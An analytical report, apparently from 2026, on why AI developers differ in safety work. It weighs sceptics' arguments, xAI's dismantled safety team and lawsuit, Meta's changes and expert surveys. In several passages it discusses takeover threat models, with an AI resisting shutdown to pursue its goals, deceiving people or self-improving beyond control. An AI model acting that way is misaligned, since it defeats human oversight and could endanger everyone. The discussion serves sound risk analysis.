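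- In September he told the broadcaster CNBC that the American safety debate was a cover for rivals' "negligence", and that Mistral would not slow down, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'A cover for the negligence'*.
- In October he again played down apocalyptic risks, and said that Mistral would catch up with the American giants within months, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026).

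The September statement is the most interesting because it implicitly concedes that powerful AI systems need care. In a French account of the interview, *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales*, Mensch blames failures in the way companies develop and deploy these systems. If he is right, Mistral should be showing its rivals how to develop and deploy them responsibly, but the Institute's reviewers failed it on both risk assessment and safety frameworks.

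If Mistral matches the American models within months, as Mensch predicted in October, it will presumably also match whatever dangerous abilities they have. And it cannot take back its open-weight models once people have downloaded them. His prediction is therefore a reason for Mistral to do more safety work, unless he thinks the American models are not dangerous either.

### Meta and Yann LeCun

At Meta, senior people dismissed safety concerns, and the dismissal faded when some of them left. The Future of Life Institute says Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist until November 2025, were the strongest opponents of existential-risk concerns at any major company. Nick Clegg, then the president of global affairs, compared the debate to a "moral panic".

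LeCun had the most scientific authority, having shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal asked him whether AI would soon be powerful enough to endanger people. "Complete B.S.," he replied, adding that existing systems lacked abilities that cats have, such as lasting memory and an understanding of the physical world.

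Zuckerberg was more selective, taking misuse seriously but putting off worrying about loss of control. In a 2024 podcast he said that concern about bioweapons "makes a lot of sense" and that he stayed up at night worrying about an untrustworthy government or company getting hold of very strong AI. But he called deception by AI systems one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said that Meta focused more on the risks it could see today.

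In 2025 Meta put Alexandr Wang in charge of its most advanced AI work. Wang had already co-written a paper that treated superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a matter of national security, and he had warned that such systems could help people engineer bioweapons. Meta has since published a safety framework that covers a wider range of catastrophic risks, and the Institute's reviewers noticed the change in attitude. This suggests that a company's position can depend on a few people and shift within about a year. It is harder to tell how much of the change was due to Wang, because Zuckerberg was in charge throughout and may have changed his own mind.

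LeCun left to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that is trying to build AI that learns how the physical world works. He had long said language models could not do this.

### Other sceptics, and what they reject

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI and also releases models of its own. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a conference in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Dario Amodei says about AI. He accused Amodei of thinking AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and argued that anyone who wants AI to be safe should develop it in the open. Huang was disputing who should build AI and how, and did not claim that safety is unimportant. He also has a financial interest, since Nvidia would sell fewer chips if developers slowed down.

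Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works in Paris, does not run an AI company and so has less at stake. In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he called superintelligence a "science-fiction term". He did not mind people occasionally discussing far-fetched ideas, but thought it very harmful for such ideas to dominate public debate, as they had since Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September. He attributed much of the alarm to young employees who had never built real products for real customers.

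None of these people rejects all safety work. Zuckerberg worries about bioweapons, Mensch about manipulation of voters and Huang about secrecy. Even Cerenaut, which Fitzgerald and colleagues coded as dismissive, wrote about job losses, racial bias and misinformation. A developer can thus reject extinction risk and still have good reason to test its models, protect them from theft and stop criminals from using them. When such a developer does little of this, its scepticism about extinction does not explain why. (Elon Musk has the opposite problem: he warns of extinction while his company xAI does very little about it.)

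### "Present methods cannot become dangerous"

LeCun has given this argument a mathematical form. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose that each token has a small probability e of taking the answer off course, and that the model can never get back on course. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct at the end is then

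P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is one in a thousand, about 37% of answers are still correct after 1,000 tokens, and only about one in 22,000 after 10,000. A bigger model might have a smaller e, but P would still shrink towards zero as the task got longer. If this argument were right, language models would be hopeless at the long sequences of actions that a serious cyberattack or an escape from human control would require.

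The weak point is the assumption that errors are permanent. A model that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try again, much as a human programmer does. Anthropic's Mythos could write attacks on virtually every major operating system and web browser because it could recover from errors in this way. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. The US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds, the Future of Life Institute reports. The government may have overreacted, but it was responding to a real risk.

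This argument relied on a prediction about what AI would be able to do that no longer held by 2026. Mensch's broader doubts from 2024 are also out of date, at least about cyberattacks. His case is stronger on biological weapons, because the lack of controlled trials leaves the public evidence weaker than it should be. That gap is a reason to run the trials, and it doesn't justify assuming that the models are harmless.

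LeCun could still be right that language models will never reach superintelligence by themselves, but a system that can break into computers on a large scale is dangerous even if it understands the physical world less well than a cat does. LeCun's own company is also trying to develop the abilities he says are missing. If it succeeds, his main reason for not worrying will no longer apply.

### "Engineers will make AI safe as they build it"

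LeCun made a subtler point in May 2024, when he compared research on controlling superintelligence to research on jet safety in 1925. Nobody could have made a transatlantic jet safe then, because nobody had invented the turbojet. Jets later became very reliable through decades of careful engineering, without any earlier science of jet safety. By analogy, researchers trying to control machines that do not yet exist are likely to study the wrong problems.

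He has also proposed systems that would choose actions by working out which ones best satisfied a set of objectives, some of which engineers would hard-wire as guardrails. With the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued in 2019 that intelligence does not by itself produce a desire for power. In their view, evolution gave people the urge to dominate one another, and engineers need not give it to a machine. Hawkins's argument about the neocortex is much the same.

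This argument has some merit. Much early writing on AI risk imagined machines quite unlike today's language models, and some of it has been of little practical use. But two parts of the argument are weak.

One argument is about motives, but a machine does not need an urge to dominate in order to resist control. If it can plan and has almost any goal, it may work out that it will fail if somebody switches it off, and that more money or computing power would help it succeed. Guardrails are meant to prevent this, but researchers on LIDA, an academic project in the 2020 survey, pointed out how hard it is to define human ethics precisely enough to program. Other researchers, including Ben Goertzel, who leads the AGI project OpenCog, reply that developers can train a system to have safe goals and that the process is not especially fragile. The question is still open, and only experiments on real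 systems are likely to settle it.

The other argument compares AI with aircraft. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and made manufacturers fix the faults they found. This worked because no single crash could destroy the industry's ability to learn from it. It also relied on independent investigators, whom AI developers mostly lack. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI, which scored best on risk assessment, disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after its staff had been using it widely for some time.

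LeCun's argument concerns when to do safety work and gives no reason to skip it. His comparison made more sense when capable AI agents were hypothetical. Companies now sell them, so by his own reasoning the engineering should be well under way. As of 2026 it is no longer too early to start, though the belief that engineers can solve the problem may still prove correct. A developer that relies on that belief should be able to point to the engineers who are doing the work.

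### "Warnings serve the companies that give them"

Mensch, Özkural and Huang all suspect that people who warn about AI have something to gain. Regulation does tend to favour large companies. Safety rules that cost $10 million a year to follow would barely affect Google but could ruin a company with 20 employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman urged the US Senate in 2023 to require licences for AI developers, when his company was ahead of nearly everyone. More recently, both Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would support a slowdown if well-resourced companies in several countries all stopped at once. To a French company like Mensch's, that could look like a plan to keep American companies in the lead.

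The companies' lobbying does not fit the theory very well, however. The Future of Life Institute's records show that OpenAI:

- lobbied in 2023 to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act;
- opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside evaluations and incident reports, in 2024;
- told Congress through Altman in 2025 that a requirement for government approval would be "disastrous".

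Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, helped set up Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and opposes rules such as compulsory safety tests before release. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly. Google opposed SB 1047 too, although Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has compared the risks of AI to those of climate change. If these companies were warning about AI to obtain regulation, they would hardly spend so much effort fighting it.

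Anthropic fits Mensch's theory better. It endorsed safety laws in California and Illinois and gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. OpenAI also supported the Illinois law. But a company that sincerely feared catastrophe would do the same things, so we can't use this evidence to distinguish the two motives, and Anthropic may well have both.

Motives are also a poor guide to whether a warning is true. A company that sells smoke alarms benefits when people fear fire, but fire is still a real danger. Some of the most prominent warnings come from people who do not work for an AI company, such as Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. Mensch has a financial interest too, because he runs a company that would have to spend more on safety if people believed the warnings.

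Nothing that happened in 2026 has refuted this argument, because it never depended on predictions about AI's abilities. At its best, it supports rules that fall mainly on the largest developers, but it has no bearing on how dangerous their models are.

### "Distant risks distract from present harm"

Cerenaut argued in 2019 that discussing extinction takes up time officials could spend helping AI's identifiable victims, and Mensch made this part of his argument in February 2026. Their reasoning is that legislators and journalists can attend to only so many things at once. Families have already sued OpenAI and Google over suicides in which they say a chatbot played a part, and people have used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of children.

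One test of the argument is how the sceptics behave. The Index gives Mistral an F in Current Harms, compared with a B- for Anthropic and a C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If Mistral had set distant risks aside to concentrate on present ones, it should have done well in this category. Its grade does not merely reflect what the reviewers thought of Mensch's opinions, because its models also performed far worse than most on standard safety tests designed by outside researchers.

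This is only one company, and it is smaller and poorer than its American rivals. DeepSeek says nothing about extreme risks and did badly on the same tests. Meta, which for years said it preferred to focus on present risks, received a D-, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding against it over children's safety. Across the Index, the three companies that do most about catastrophic risk also do at least as much as anyone else about everyday harm. One would expect this if both kinds of work draw on the same skills. For example, a method that stops a chatbot from encouraging suicide may also help stop it from explaining how to make a weapon.

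There can still be a conflict over public attention, and Jordan may be right that constant talk of doom is bad for young people. But "distant" was a prediction, and it has not held up well now that models can attack software by themselves. The argument's moral point, that today's victims matter, is correct and does not depend on any forecast.

### "Being succeeded by AI is acceptable"

A few researchers accept that AI may displace humanity and think this would not necessarily be bad. Fitzgerald and colleagues trace the idea to writers who believed that AGI should benefit the cosmos and might do so by creating beings morally better than people. Hugo de Garis, who once ran an artificial-brain laboratory in China, suggested that a world with such beings might be worth creating even if it eliminated humans. Goertzel, who holds a milder version, thought that "legacy humans" should get to choose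 whether to continue in the new world.

Richard Sutton is the best-known defender of succession today. He is a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and he joined John Carmack's AGI company, Keen Technologies, in 2023. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, he argued that succession by AI, or by AI-enhanced people, is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no single body speaks for humanity or can make everyone agree on how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates; they will not stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He thinks we can choose whether to see these successors as our offspring or as strangers.

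Even if all four of his premises are true, they show only that succession will happen at some point. That does not make it good, just as the certainty that people will die does not make it acceptable to kill them. Nor does it show that succession should come in 20 years instead of 2,000.

The premises also don't show that the successors would be worth having. Parents are usually glad to be outlived by children who love, think and enjoy their lives, but an AI that took control might have no experiences at all, or might spend the rest of time on a pointless task that its developers had set it by mistake. Sutton's view therefore implies that a great deal of safety work is needed, because anyone who wants worthy successors has to know how to give an AI good values and how to check that it has them, and these are central problems in safety research.

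A developer that builds humanity's replacement also makes that decision for eight billion people without their consent, and most of them would presumably refuse. Goertzel's condition that humans should choose for themselves is hard to meet without reliable control over the AI.

This position always assumed that AI would become extremely capable, so events in 2026 have not weakened it. But very few developers hold it. Only five of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey stated transhumanist goals, meaning that they were building AGI partly to benefit advanced beings other than ordinary humans.

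### How sure does a sceptic need to be?

Someone might find each of these arguments doubtful and still think that together they make catastrophe unlikely. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe a model of one kind of catastrophe, in which a self-improving AI takes over the planet. For this to happen:

1. superintelligence must be possible;
2. somebody must build the AI that starts to improve itself;
3. people must fail to contain it;
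4. they must also fail to give it safe goals;
5. it must not arrive at safe goals of its own accord;
6. nothing must deter it from pursuing its goals.

The probability of the catastrophe is the product of the six probabilities, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold. If each is 50%, the product is about 1.6%. If each is 10%, it is one in a million. Sceptics often stress, with some justification, how quickly such long chains become improbable. But the low total depends on being confident that each step is unlikely, and the model leaves out other routes to disaster, such as a terrorist using AI to make a weapon.

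Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests handling disagreement about such numbers by calculating the risk for a range of values, such as those from a poll of experts, and taking the average, since nobody knows the true probabilities. This makes the risk hard to dismiss outright. If two equally credible experts put it at 20% and 0.01%, the average is about 10%, and it would barely change if the sceptical expert lowered her figure to zero. Similarly, someone who is 90% sure that LeCun is right, but thinks there would be a 10% risk if he were wrong, should put the overall risk at 1% or more.

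In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio concludes that without a convincing reason to rule the danger out, people should admit their uncertainty and take precautions. The objection that this could justify unlimited spending on any imaginable disaster works against a risk of one in a trillion, but not against a 1% risk of killing everyone, which would mean an average of about 80 million deaths.

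A better reply for sceptics is that a large risk justifies safety research only if the research reduces it. Mensch and LeCun seldom argue this way. Some of the experts who graded the Index come close, because they doubt that the leading labs' favourite methods would work, though they also want companies to do much more about catastrophic risk.

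## Which developers neglect safety without arguing against it?

xAI is the clearest example. Its founder, Elon Musk, has warned for more than a decade that AI could destroy humanity, but in mid-2026 outside reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company. Meta, which had the same grade as xAI in the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, has since begun to do more. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud may also neglect safety, though they disclose so little that it is hard to be sure.

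### Musk's warnings

According to Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025), Musk has publicly called AI an existential threat since 2014 and has campaigned for stricter regulation. When he set up xAI in 2023, he presented it as a safer rival to OpenAI, which he had co-founded. In 2024 he backed SB 1047, the California safety bill that OpenAI and Google opposed. His support is better evidence of sincerity than a speech would be, because the bill would probably have applied to xAI too. But Musk backed the bill personally, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found xAI "largely silent on most policy questions" and saw a gap between his statements and the company's actions.

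Musk's tone has since changed. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, he said it would be "foolish to assume" that people could keep control of AI vastly more intelligent than themselves, but he was not sure that AI was the risk that worried him most. He most wanted intelligence and consciousness to spread through the universe, ideally with humans "along for the ride". He hoped to achieve this by giving Grok the right values, above all a desire to understand the universe, because he thought a curious AI would want to see how humanity develops.

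The commentator Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, objects in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that such an AI might find many other things more interesting than people. This is a good objection, and an AI that valued humans only as a curiosity might also keep only a few of them in a laboratory.

Even if Musk's plan is sound, somebody at xAI has to work out how to give Grok these values and how to check that it has kept them. Musk does not dismiss safety the way Mistral's Arthur Mensch does. By his own account, the danger is real and the solution requires technical work, so it is fair to ask how much of that work xAI does.

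### Late reports and loose limits

xAI published its first safety framework as a draft in February 2025. In xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), the company covered malicious use and loss of control, but only for future models "not currently in development". The draft thus placed no limits on anything that xAI was building at the time. The company promised an updated version within three months and took more than six.

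In July 2025, before the final version was ready, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. At a summit in Seoul the year before, it had promised to disclose its models' abilities and to be open about its risk assessments. Google and OpenAI had published some of their reports late, but Nolan found that xAI had disclosed no safety testing for earlier versions of Grok either. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety who advised xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, but he gave no results.

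Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's failure to publish the report "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, but he was right to ask which tests xAI ran, whether it ran them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

On 20 August xAI published a final framework and its first system card, the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The card describes tests of how easily people could abuse the model, whether the model had worrying tendencies, and whether its abilities could help with weapons or hacking.

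xAI's final *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set a loose limit on loss of control. xAI would consider a model acceptable if it was dishonest less than half of the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Zach Stein-Perlman objects in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (AI Lab Watch) that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". He seems right, because a model could be truthful in conversation and still pursue a harmful goal when it acts by itself. xAI did say it planned to add limits based on other tests.

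The company has published system cards regularly since then, and they document some real work against misuse. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes filters that reject certain requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and sexual images of children. According to the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company trained the model on examples of reasoning about which requests to refuse, then rewarded it for handling both harmless and harmful questions well. By August 2026 the company was running most of its tests on the version it released, according to the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. This is good practice because a model's behaviour can change late in training.

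xAI's main test of refusals is weaker. The company has a private set of requests that break its rules, and a second model judges whether Grok helped with each one. It used the same test for Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. Repeating a test makes it easier to compare versions. But each request in this one is a single message, whereas a determined person can wear a model down over a long conversation, and outsiders cannot check how hard the questions are.

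The Index's reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment. For example, xAI had published nothing on how well Grok could do AI research, which matters because this ability could let AI systems improve themselves faster than people can check them. Microsoft, which offers Grok to its business customers, reported in *Grok 4.20 Reasoning* that it had evaluated the model and found it less safe than others it offered.

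xAI updated its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) on 31 December 2025, the day before a California law began to require such a framework. It cites that law and includes some useful threat analysis, for which the reviewers gave credit. Their most serious complaint was that nobody had been explicitly given authority to act when a model crossed one of the framework's thresholds. They also found no advisory, audit or oversight body, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". Without a rule linking test results to release decisions, a company can learn that its model could help someone make a weapon and still release it.

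xAI issued another version on 30 June 2026, four weeks after the Institute stopped collecting evidence. The new *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) follows the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to define who is responsible for managing severe risks. The reviewers' complaint about authority may therefore be out of date. A better test will be what xAI does when a model fails.

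### "Everyone's job is safety"

xAI once had a safety team, and most or all of it had gone by February 2026. That month Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety efforts, announced that he was leaving. Six of the company's 12 founders had by then departed, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI's founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Departures are common after a merger, and SpaceX had just acquired xAI. Musk said that the company had parted with some people in a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution", as The Decoder reported in *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

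Two former employees gave the news site The Verge a different account. One said that "safety is a dead org at xAI" and that the company no longer did much to review its models beyond basic filters. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that engineers put their changes straight into the public product. This person thought Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as censorship. Both sources were anonymous, and people who have left a company unhappily may exaggerate. The claim of "zero safety" is too strong, because xAI continued to train its models to refuse some requests. But Musk did not deny that the safety team was gone.

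Instead he defended having no safety team. When Mowshowitz posted the quotations, he replied that "Everyone's job is safety" and that this was better than "some fake department with no power". He said that Tesla has no safety team and makes the safest car, and that SpaceX has none and flies the safest rocket.

The remark about fake departments has some truth to it. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a grand title but very likely got a small fraction of the computing power its members expected. A safety team without power can reassure outsiders while changing nothing, which is a reason to give the team power.

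The comparison with cars and rockets doesn't support Musk's position either. Mowshowitz points out that Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team and SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance. Regulators can also make Tesla recall its cars, and NASA can refuse to put astronauts on a SpaceX rocket. No comparable outsider could routinely stop xAI from releasing Grok, so xAI had a greater need for people inside the company who could.

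The complaint about censorship might explain part of xAI's record. Someone can fear extinction and still dislike chatbots that lecture their users or refuse harmless questions. But if that were Musk's only objection, xAI could have dropped some of Grok's restrictions and still studied how to keep advanced AI under control. The company has no papers on the Institute's list of safety research, and the reviewers failed it on Existential Safety, the domain closest to Musk's warnings.

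On the *Trust & Safety* page of its website, xAI says that it hires safety researchers and tests its models from early training to release. It has not disclosed how many safety researchers it employs. The Institute sent its questionnaire in April 2026, two months after the departures, and for the first time since the Index began, xAI did not return it. The company may have chosen not to answer, or it may no longer have had anyone responsible for answering.

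Pressure from the White House may now bring the team back. On 29 September 2026 xAI and five other American companies signed a voluntary accord on safety practices, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. In December the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If xAI forms its safety team as promised, it will have the kind of department that Musk ridiculed in February. It will matter a great deal whether that team can delay a release.

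### Devin Kim's allegations

The most detailed account of safety work inside xAI comes from a lawsuit that no court has yet decided. Devin Kim, an engineer, joined the company in 2024 and rose to a senior position within months. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX in Santa Clara County Superior Court in California. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) sets out his main allegations:

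- He repeatedly complained that xAI was failing to prioritise safety, which in his view "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law.
- Musk expected the company to carry out appropriate safety testing, but Ba, who was Kim's supervisor, ignored those instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed.
- Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give a presentation on AI safety to the company's leaders.

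Kim accuses both companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge and seeks unspecified damages.

Kim repeated some of these claims at a New York City Council hearing on 16 October. Kang (2026) reports in *xAI Safety* that Kim told the council he had built systems used to train Grok and had warned that it could help people make bombs and biological weapons. He also alleged that the company pressed him to bypass safety features and that his boss called safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway.

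Neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately commented on the lawsuit. At the hearing, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who works on government relations at SpaceX, said she did not know about the incident. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, later told reporters she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath. But xAI dismissed Kim months before SpaceX bought it, so Castillo Madrid may well not have known the details. It would be more surprising if she had never heard of the case, which the press had covered widely in June.

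No court had tested the claims when eWeek published *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026), and Kang mentioned no ruling or settlement four months later. Kim has a financial interest in the outcome, and he filed the suit three days before SpaceX was due to sell shares to the public, when the company would have especially wanted to avoid bad publicity. He also now runs the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the risks he describes. But Hendrycks, who belongs to the same centre, defended xAI over Grok 4 in 2025, so the centre was not simply hostile to the company.

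The public record supports Kim's claim that xAI gave safety a low priority, but it does not show why the company fired him, which is the central legal question. Kim blames Ba for safety's low priority and says that Musk wanted proper testing, whereas one of The Verge's sources blames Musk. If Ba had been the main obstacle, safety work should have recovered after he left. The reviewers saw no sign of this by June 2026, although four months is a short time to rebuild a team.

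If Kim's report is accurate, the remark that AI "will kill us all anyway" would help explain how a company can believe in catastrophe and do little about it. Someone who thinks disaster is certain has as little reason to pay for safety research as someone who thinks it is impossible.

### Meta's change of course

Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Index while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both had a D in December 2025, so their order then meant little. By the summer of 2026 Meta's score was about twice xAI's. Part of that gap could be because Meta answered the questionnaire and xAI did not. But Meta was also clearly ahead on Safety Frameworks, where the reviewers mainly judged published documents.

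After Alexandr Wang arrived and Yann LeCun left in 2025, Meta published a fuller safety framework. It gives more detail on how Meta identifies risks and how people could use its models to cause harm, and it also covers loss of control. Meta has run more tests itself and arranged more by outsiders, and it pays people who find flaws in its systems that could contribute to a catastrophe.

These are improvements in conduct as well as tone. Outside testing and bug reports cost money, and the results can embarrass a company.

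The reviewers thought Meta's analysis of threats was strong overall but inadequate for chemical and biological weapons, which are among the gravest misuse risks. Its tests did not cover a model's ability to manipulate people against their interests. Meta's framework narrows the risks that count and gives the board no power over whether to release a model. It also leaves some thresholds undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta has crossed them. The company also weakened its pause pledge, and the reviewers gave it an F for Existential Safety, the same grade as xAI.

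They were particularly critical of how Meta treats dissent. Its whistleblowing policy is reasonable on paper, but the Future of Life Institute reports that Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which someone promises not to criticise the company, and has suppressed dissent in other cases. Employees who have seen a company punish its critics are less likely to report a dangerous model, even if the company has promised to protect whistleblowers.

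This also makes Meta harder to compare with xAI. Much of what is known about xAI's safety team comes from former employees who talked. If former Meta employees are afraid to do the same, a lack of similar stories about Meta is weak evidence that its safety work is better.

### How to recognise neglect

Outsiders can learn a good deal from when a developer publishes its test results. A developer that takes testing seriously will usually have them ready before a release, because it needs them to decide whether to go ahead. xAI published its report on Grok 4 more than a month after releasing the model. One late report may be an accident, but xAI had also missed its own deadline for its safety framework.

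It also matters whether a model could fail the developer's tests and what would happen if it did. A limit that allows a model to lie 49% of the time will rarely stop a release, and even a strict limit achieves little if nobody has to act when a model exceeds it. By contrast, when Anthropic postponed training its next model in November 2026, outsiders could see that safety concerns had changed a commercial plan.

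Staffing is another clue, especially when safety staff leave and the company does not say who has taken over their work. Small teams can lose several members by chance, but the departures at xAI were more worrying because the founder responded by arguing against having a safety department at all.

The dates of a company's documents are a weaker sign of neglect. A framework published the day before a law requires it suggests that the company was in no hurry, but several other developers also updated theirs as legal deadlines approached, including some that had published detailed frameworks long before any law required them.

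Silence by itself proves little, since careful developers have reasons for it too. They may want to hide their methods from competitors, or avoid telling attackers where their safeguards are weak. Suppose that half of all developers neglect safety, and that 90% of those and 50% of the careful ones say nothing about it. These figures are only illustrative. Among the silent developers, the proportion that neglect safety would be

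0.45 / (0.45 + 0.25) ≈ 64%.

Learning that a company is silent would raise the probability of neglect from 50% to 64%, which is far from proof. If Hendrycks was right, for example, xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities at a time when outsiders could see no evidence of it.

A company's silence about safety is more suspicious if it has promised to speak, used to answer the same questions, or has former employees who say that its safety work has stopped. All three apply to xAI. They do not apply in the same way to DeepSeek, whose silence may be partly due to Chinese law and custom. Alibaba Cloud is even harder to classify. It has published no safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute reports that both its Qwen developers and Alibaba's security staff work on safety, and the reviewers gave it some credit for having dedicated teams.

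## Why do developers start with different priorities?

Developers tend to do serious work on catastrophic risk when the people who control them fear a catastrophe and hire others who share that fear. The formal powers of boards and trusts seem to matter less, and customers mostly reward other kinds of safety. The evidence comes from about nine companies, and the possible causes overlap. Anthropic, for example, has worried founders, an unusual board and mainly business customers, so its record cannot show which of these matters most.

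### What AI experts believe

AI experts disagree enormously about the chance of catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out why by surveying 111 of them. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of those who replied were academics. Only 18 worked in industry and 10 in AI safety, and most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the survey. Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for four of the statements:

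| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were the most inclined to think the risks were overstated, but the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. The sample included so few of them that both differences from the academics could be due to chance. Still, the pattern makes sense, given the commercial value of reliable models. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That share may be too high, since people who care about safety were probably more willing to answer.

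Field also found that the people who knew least about safety research worried least. About 63% of participants had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same things along the way, such as self-preservation. The better participants knew the idea, the less they agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, with a correlation of −0.30 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one).

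The strongest correlation between familiarity with a safety idea and any of the main beliefs about risk was weak. Its square is 0.09, so differences in familiarity account for about 9% of the variation in answers. Familiarity with the alignment problem in general had a correlation of only −0.10 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. These correlations are too weak to support Field's suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The influence could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

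The survey included an experiment in which Field gave each participant one of four passages at random and asked for the same ratings before and after reading. Three passages warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Worry rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, which is very different from years of working beside people who study the problem.

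### Does the job shape the belief?

Anthropic's staff expect much faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares how 1,334 of the company's employees and 10,980 US adults answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. It found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of US workers thought the same of their own work.

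Of the two polls, only the public's allowed "don't know" as an answer, according to a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Between 12% and 21% of the public chose it, depending on the question, and the researchers left them out. Including them would have widened the gap between the public and the staff by lowering the share of adults who predicted a Nobel-level discovery. When the public poll was repeated in September, 44% predicted one, still less than half the staff's share.

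Sacher and colleagues think the two groups differ in their experience of AI, not in their theories about it. Both largely agreed on what AI could already do. People who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. But 59% of the staff who answered said that AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the US adults who use AI at work. Someone who sees such time savings every day may well expect more from AI in the next few years.

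This is some evidence that a job can shape beliefs about progress. The survey did not cover how much Anthropic should spend on safety, and expecting rapid progress could lead someone to favour spending more or less. A person who thinks AI will soon match the best scientists has more reason to study its dangers now, but also more reason to hurry to build it first.

People who work on AI differ in how much they fear it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that many people who build AI or use it obsessively worry that it could destroy humanity, while most people see it as a cleverer Google search. But in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described surveys in which AI experts were far more optimistic than the American public. These findings can both be true, because experts may expect AI to bring large benefits and still think there is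 a 10% chance that it goes terribly wrong, and because the people who design chatbots at a large lab are only a small part of the field.

Financial incentives may lead some developers to play down AI's dangers, but they don't seem to be the whole explanation. Anthropic's leaders have become extremely rich from their shares, yet one of them, Amodei, says there is a substantial chance that AI destroys humanity. His warnings could also be self-interested, since they make the product sound powerful. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people as they changed jobs, which none of these surveys did.

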